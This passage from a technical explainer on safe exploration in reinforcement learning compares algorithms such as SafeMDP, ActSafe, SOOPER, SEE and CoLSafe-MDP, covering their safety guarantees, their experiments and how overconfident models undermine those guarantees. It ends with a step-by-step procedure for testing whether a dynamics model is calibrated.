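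Suppose A2 gives a small reward, B4 gives a large one, and the other cells give none. A robot that only sought reward would stay in A2 after the first round and never certify B4. SafeMDP visits B2 and B3 because they might be expanders. It would not measure C1 repeatedly, because even the top of C1's range, 1.5, is too low to certify a neighbour. If C1 were a hollow that the robot could not leave, SafeMDP would exclude it despite its positive margin.

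Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the result of each move is known in advance and that the unknown safety value varies smoothly.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes. It explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area. When the rover wasn't required to have a way back, it soon got stuck, and without the safety check it drove over the edge of a crater. However, they used narrower intervals than their theorem requires, because the theorem's settings made the rover very cautious.

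### ActSafe: an expansion phase without task reward

SafeMDP lists every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. ActSafe, the algorithm by As and colleagues, works with policies and a learned dynamics model instead. The model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ for the prediction. ActSafe treats every dynamics function within β standard deviations of the predictions as plausible.

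ActSafe is pessimistic about cost. In its practical version, a policy π is allowed only if

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible dynamics f

where J_c is the expected cost of an episode. Training then has two phases. During expansion, ActSafe ignores the task reward and runs the allowed policy with the largest total σ along its path. It is optimistic here, since it also assumes the plausible dynamics under which the policy would meet the most uncertainty. With the routes in the first table, it would choose the back street. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task reward and continues to restrict itself to allowed policies.

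As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the idealised version keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit. After enough expansion episodes, its policy is also nearly as good as the best one that safe expansion can reach. The bound on how many episodes this takes grows at least as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

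In tests with Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A version that planned with the average model, ignoring uncertainty about cost, did incur costs, but it earned more reward on the task afterwards than the pessimistic original.

For three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Over ten training runs, ActSafe violated the limit much less than three other methods, with slightly lower returns than the best of them. When the robot earned a reward only on success, ActSafe far outperformed a version that collected data purely for reward. But all the agents first had 200,000 steps in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. The tests are therefore evidence that ActSafe learns more safely after a supervised start, but they don't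 show that it is safe from the first step.

### SOOPER: explore until the fallback is needed

An agent can earn very little reward during a separate expansion phase. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, drops this phase. It starts with a fallback policy, trained cautiously in a simulator or on offline data, and lets a new policy act as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within the limit.

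**Pessimistic cost of the fallback.** SOOPER estimates what the episode would still cost if the robot took action a now and followed the fallback afterwards:

Q_pess(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ (c + wσ)]

Here σ is the model's uncertainty at each step and w is a weight. Adding wσ to every cost replaces a search for the worst plausible dynamics, which would take too much computation.

**Online cost tracking.** At step t, SOOPER adds this estimate to the discounted cost that the robot has already incurred. It allows the new policy's action if

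cost so far + γᵗ Q_pess(s, a) < d

Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. If the robot has used 6 and the pessimistic estimate is 3, the total is 9, so the new policy continues. If it has used 7 and the estimate is 3.5, the total is 10.5, so the fallback takes over. The published rule repeats the check at every step, but the proof assumes that the fallback, once it takes over, stays in control until the episode ends. An implementation should therefore keep the fallback in control until then.

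The new policy trains inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback would still earn. For example, if a fast run on gravel gains 90 metres before that point and the fallback would gain at least 70 more, the run is worth 160 metres. If braking earlier would gain 240 metres without triggering the fallback, the policy learns to brake earlier. The training needs no Lagrange multiplier, because ending episodes early already discourages unsafe behaviour. SAILR, the filter described earlier, uses a fixed penalty instead of the fallback's estimated reward.

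SOOPER adds a reward proportional to the uncertainty σ at every simulated step. This bonus draws the robot to uncertain places, where it might find more reward. The data it collects there also reduce σ, which widens the robot's choices because σ raises the fallback's estimated cost. Suppose the cost budget is 10 and the fallback's predicted cost is 4. If uncertainty adds 3, the robot can incur a cost of up to 3 before it switches to the fallback. If new data cut that addition to 1, the limit rises to 5.

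### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost of every training episode is at most d. A second theorem bounds the total regret over N episodes by order Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. This is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics. Both theorems assume that

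- the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty (the model is "calibrated")
- the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known bounds, and the noise is Gaussian
- the fallback policy meets the limit under every dynamics function that is plausible at the start, and from any state costs no more than the best safe policy.

Even with these assumptions, the safety proof has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit on expected total cost is 10, and after the robot's next action the fallback would bring the total to either 8 or 12, with equal probability. The average is 10, and the check would allow the action if it were slightly lower. After the good outcome, the new policy may use up the remaining 2, bringing the total to about 10. After the bad one, the fallback takes over and the total is 12. The expected cost is then about 11, which exceeds the limit.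 The proof computes the average as if the fallback took over after both outcomes, but it takes over only after the bad one.

An engineer can allow for this by switching earlier, leaving a margin as large as the cost that one unlucky step could add. In the example, a threshold of 8 instead of 10 would be enough. When nothing is random, the original rule works as intended.

The limit is also only a soft constraint. The paper leaves high-probability constraints on particular states to future work.

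### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

The main experiments trained a fallback policy in one simulator and continued learning in another with different physics. There were five tasks, each with five training runs: a cart with a pole, two walking robots, a point robot among hazards and a race car. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also did so. The reported costs are averages over 128 episodes, not worst cases.

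SOOPER also stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward on the cart task with camera images. In another test, the fallback came from 2 million stored transitions of a point robot rather than from a simulator. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training, the car earned about twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback, averaged over five training runs, and it met the cost limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre and still meet the limit. A further test replaced the simulator with about ten minutes of real driving data, and the car again improved while meeting the limit.

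Other experiments removed one component at a time. On the cart and race-car tasks, the policy kept incurring high costs if simulated episodes did not end at the switch to the fallback, because nothing in training discouraged the policy from relying on it. In a navigation task with a smaller goal, policies trained from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. A policy that started with the fallback's skills but used simple braking for safety did learn, though more slowly than SOOPER. A good fallback therefore helps with learning as well as safety.

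### How far the safe area can grow

More data does not always widen the safe area, as cell A4 in the grid illustrates. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where the safe area stops growing under a hard constraint, which must hold at every step. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever plausible outcome occurs.

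Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, which lists every possible next state for each action.
2. It collects data throughout that zone and removes possibilities that the data rule out, including some outside the zone.

For example, suppose an action takes the robot to position 10 and, under the model, a slightly different action could end anywhere from 7 to 13. If the two actions differ by 0.5 and L is 2, their results can differ by at most 1, so the range shrinks to between 9 and 11. If danger starts at 12, the second action may now be added to the zone.

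The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. Once both stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium, and widening the zone further requires better prior knowledge. Yang and colleagues also prove that data from inside the zone can widen it only if the dynamics have some form of continuity.

| Simulated task | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object along a line | 8 | 100% |
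| Balancing a pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Steering a unicycle past an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

SEE never broke a constraint, but it was very sensitive to its starting assumptions. In the first task, raising L from 1.9 to 2.0 cut the share from 100% to 1%. The model was also exact in a small central region at the start, and halving that region's radius for states cut the share to 0.4%. SEE checks every combination of state and action, so it would need approximations to work on larger problems.

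### Making safe expansion cheaper to compute

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the standard calculation takes eight times as long when the number of measurements doubles. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running sums for each cell of a grid. A new measurement changes only the sums of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

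The error bound for a cell is L times the averaging radius plus a noise term. With the settings in the grid experiments, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.08, because a cell's value can differ from its neighbours' values even when those are measured perfectly. The algorithm therefore expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements than the Gaussian process alternative.

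On a 40-by-40 map of Mars, CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds to explore and had no safety violations, while the competing method took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so that comparison is unreliable. Like SafeMDP, CoLSafe-MDP assumes that the agent knows where each move leads.

### How an overconfident model defeats the guarantee

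All these methods can certify something dangerous as safe if their stated uncertainty is too small. In the grid example, suppose the engineer assumes that margins change by at most 1 per cell instead of 2. After measuring B3 at 3, give or take 0.5, the robot concludes that C4, two cells away, has a margin of at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The true margin is −1. The engineer could not detect the mistake from the measurements, since an error of 0.5 in each could explain every difference between cells. More precise measurements would reveal it, because the margins of neighbouring cells B3 and C3 differ by 2, which is more than the assumed limit of 1.

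SOOPER can fail in the same way. Suppose its model has data only from dry ground and gives a pessimistic estimate of 3.5 for the fallback's remaining cost, but the true expected cost on wet ground is 8. A robot on wet ground that has already accumulated a cost of 6 would estimate a total of 9.5 and keep exploring, even though switching to the fallback immediately would bring the expected total to 14.

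For Gaussian processes, the usual weak point is the RKHS norm, which measures how large and irregular the unknown function is. The multiplier β in the interval μ ± βσ is this norm plus a noise term. Suppose the norm is 10, the noise term is 1, μ is 3 and σ is 0.5. The correct lower bound is 3 − 11 × 0.5 = −2.5. An engineer who guessed a norm of 2 would get 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and wrongly treat the setting as proven safe.

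Engineers rarely know this norm. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt that they knew of used a rule of thumb for β, which voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that norm bounds set too low led to significant safety violations in experiments. But setting β very high can stop exploration altogether.

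Several alternatives reduce reliance on a guessed norm. Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, bases safety on an assumed Lipschitz constant, which is easier to relate to physical knowledge but can also be wrong. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) computes a cautiously high estimate of the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead uses conformal prediction, which widens or narrows the intervals according to past errors.

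### Checking whether a model is calibrated

An engineer can test a dynamics model before relying on it:

1. Set aside real transitions from many different runs, and do not train the model on them.
2. For each one, check whether the true next state lies within the model's 95% interval.
3. Count the misses. With 200 independent transitions, about 10 should fall outside, give or take 3. If 40 do, the model is overconfident.
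4. Repeat the count separately for high speeds, wet ground and places near hazards.

If the model fails the test, the engineer can widen its intervals. For example, if 95% of the errors are within 3.2 standard deviations instead of the expected 2, the multiplier should be at least 3.2. The engineer should then test the wider intervals on a second set of unused transitions. Passing still doesn't establish what the theorems assume, which is that the intervals hold for all states and actions at once, including those the robot has never tried.

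The direction of a model's errors also matters. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong and still keep the agent safe if its worst predicted outcome is at least as dangerous as the real one. A model that overestimates braking distance makes a robot move slowly, but one that underestimates it can cause a collision.

With SOOPER, as with any cost critic, the engineer can also compare predicted cost with measured cost. The comparison adds no risk, because the fallback drives to the end of the episode each time it takes over. SOOPER's estimates at the switch are pessimistic, so on average they should be higher than the measured cost. If they are lower, the engineer should stop exploring, return to the fallback if it still meets the limit on its own, and collect data under supervision in the conditions where the predictions failed.
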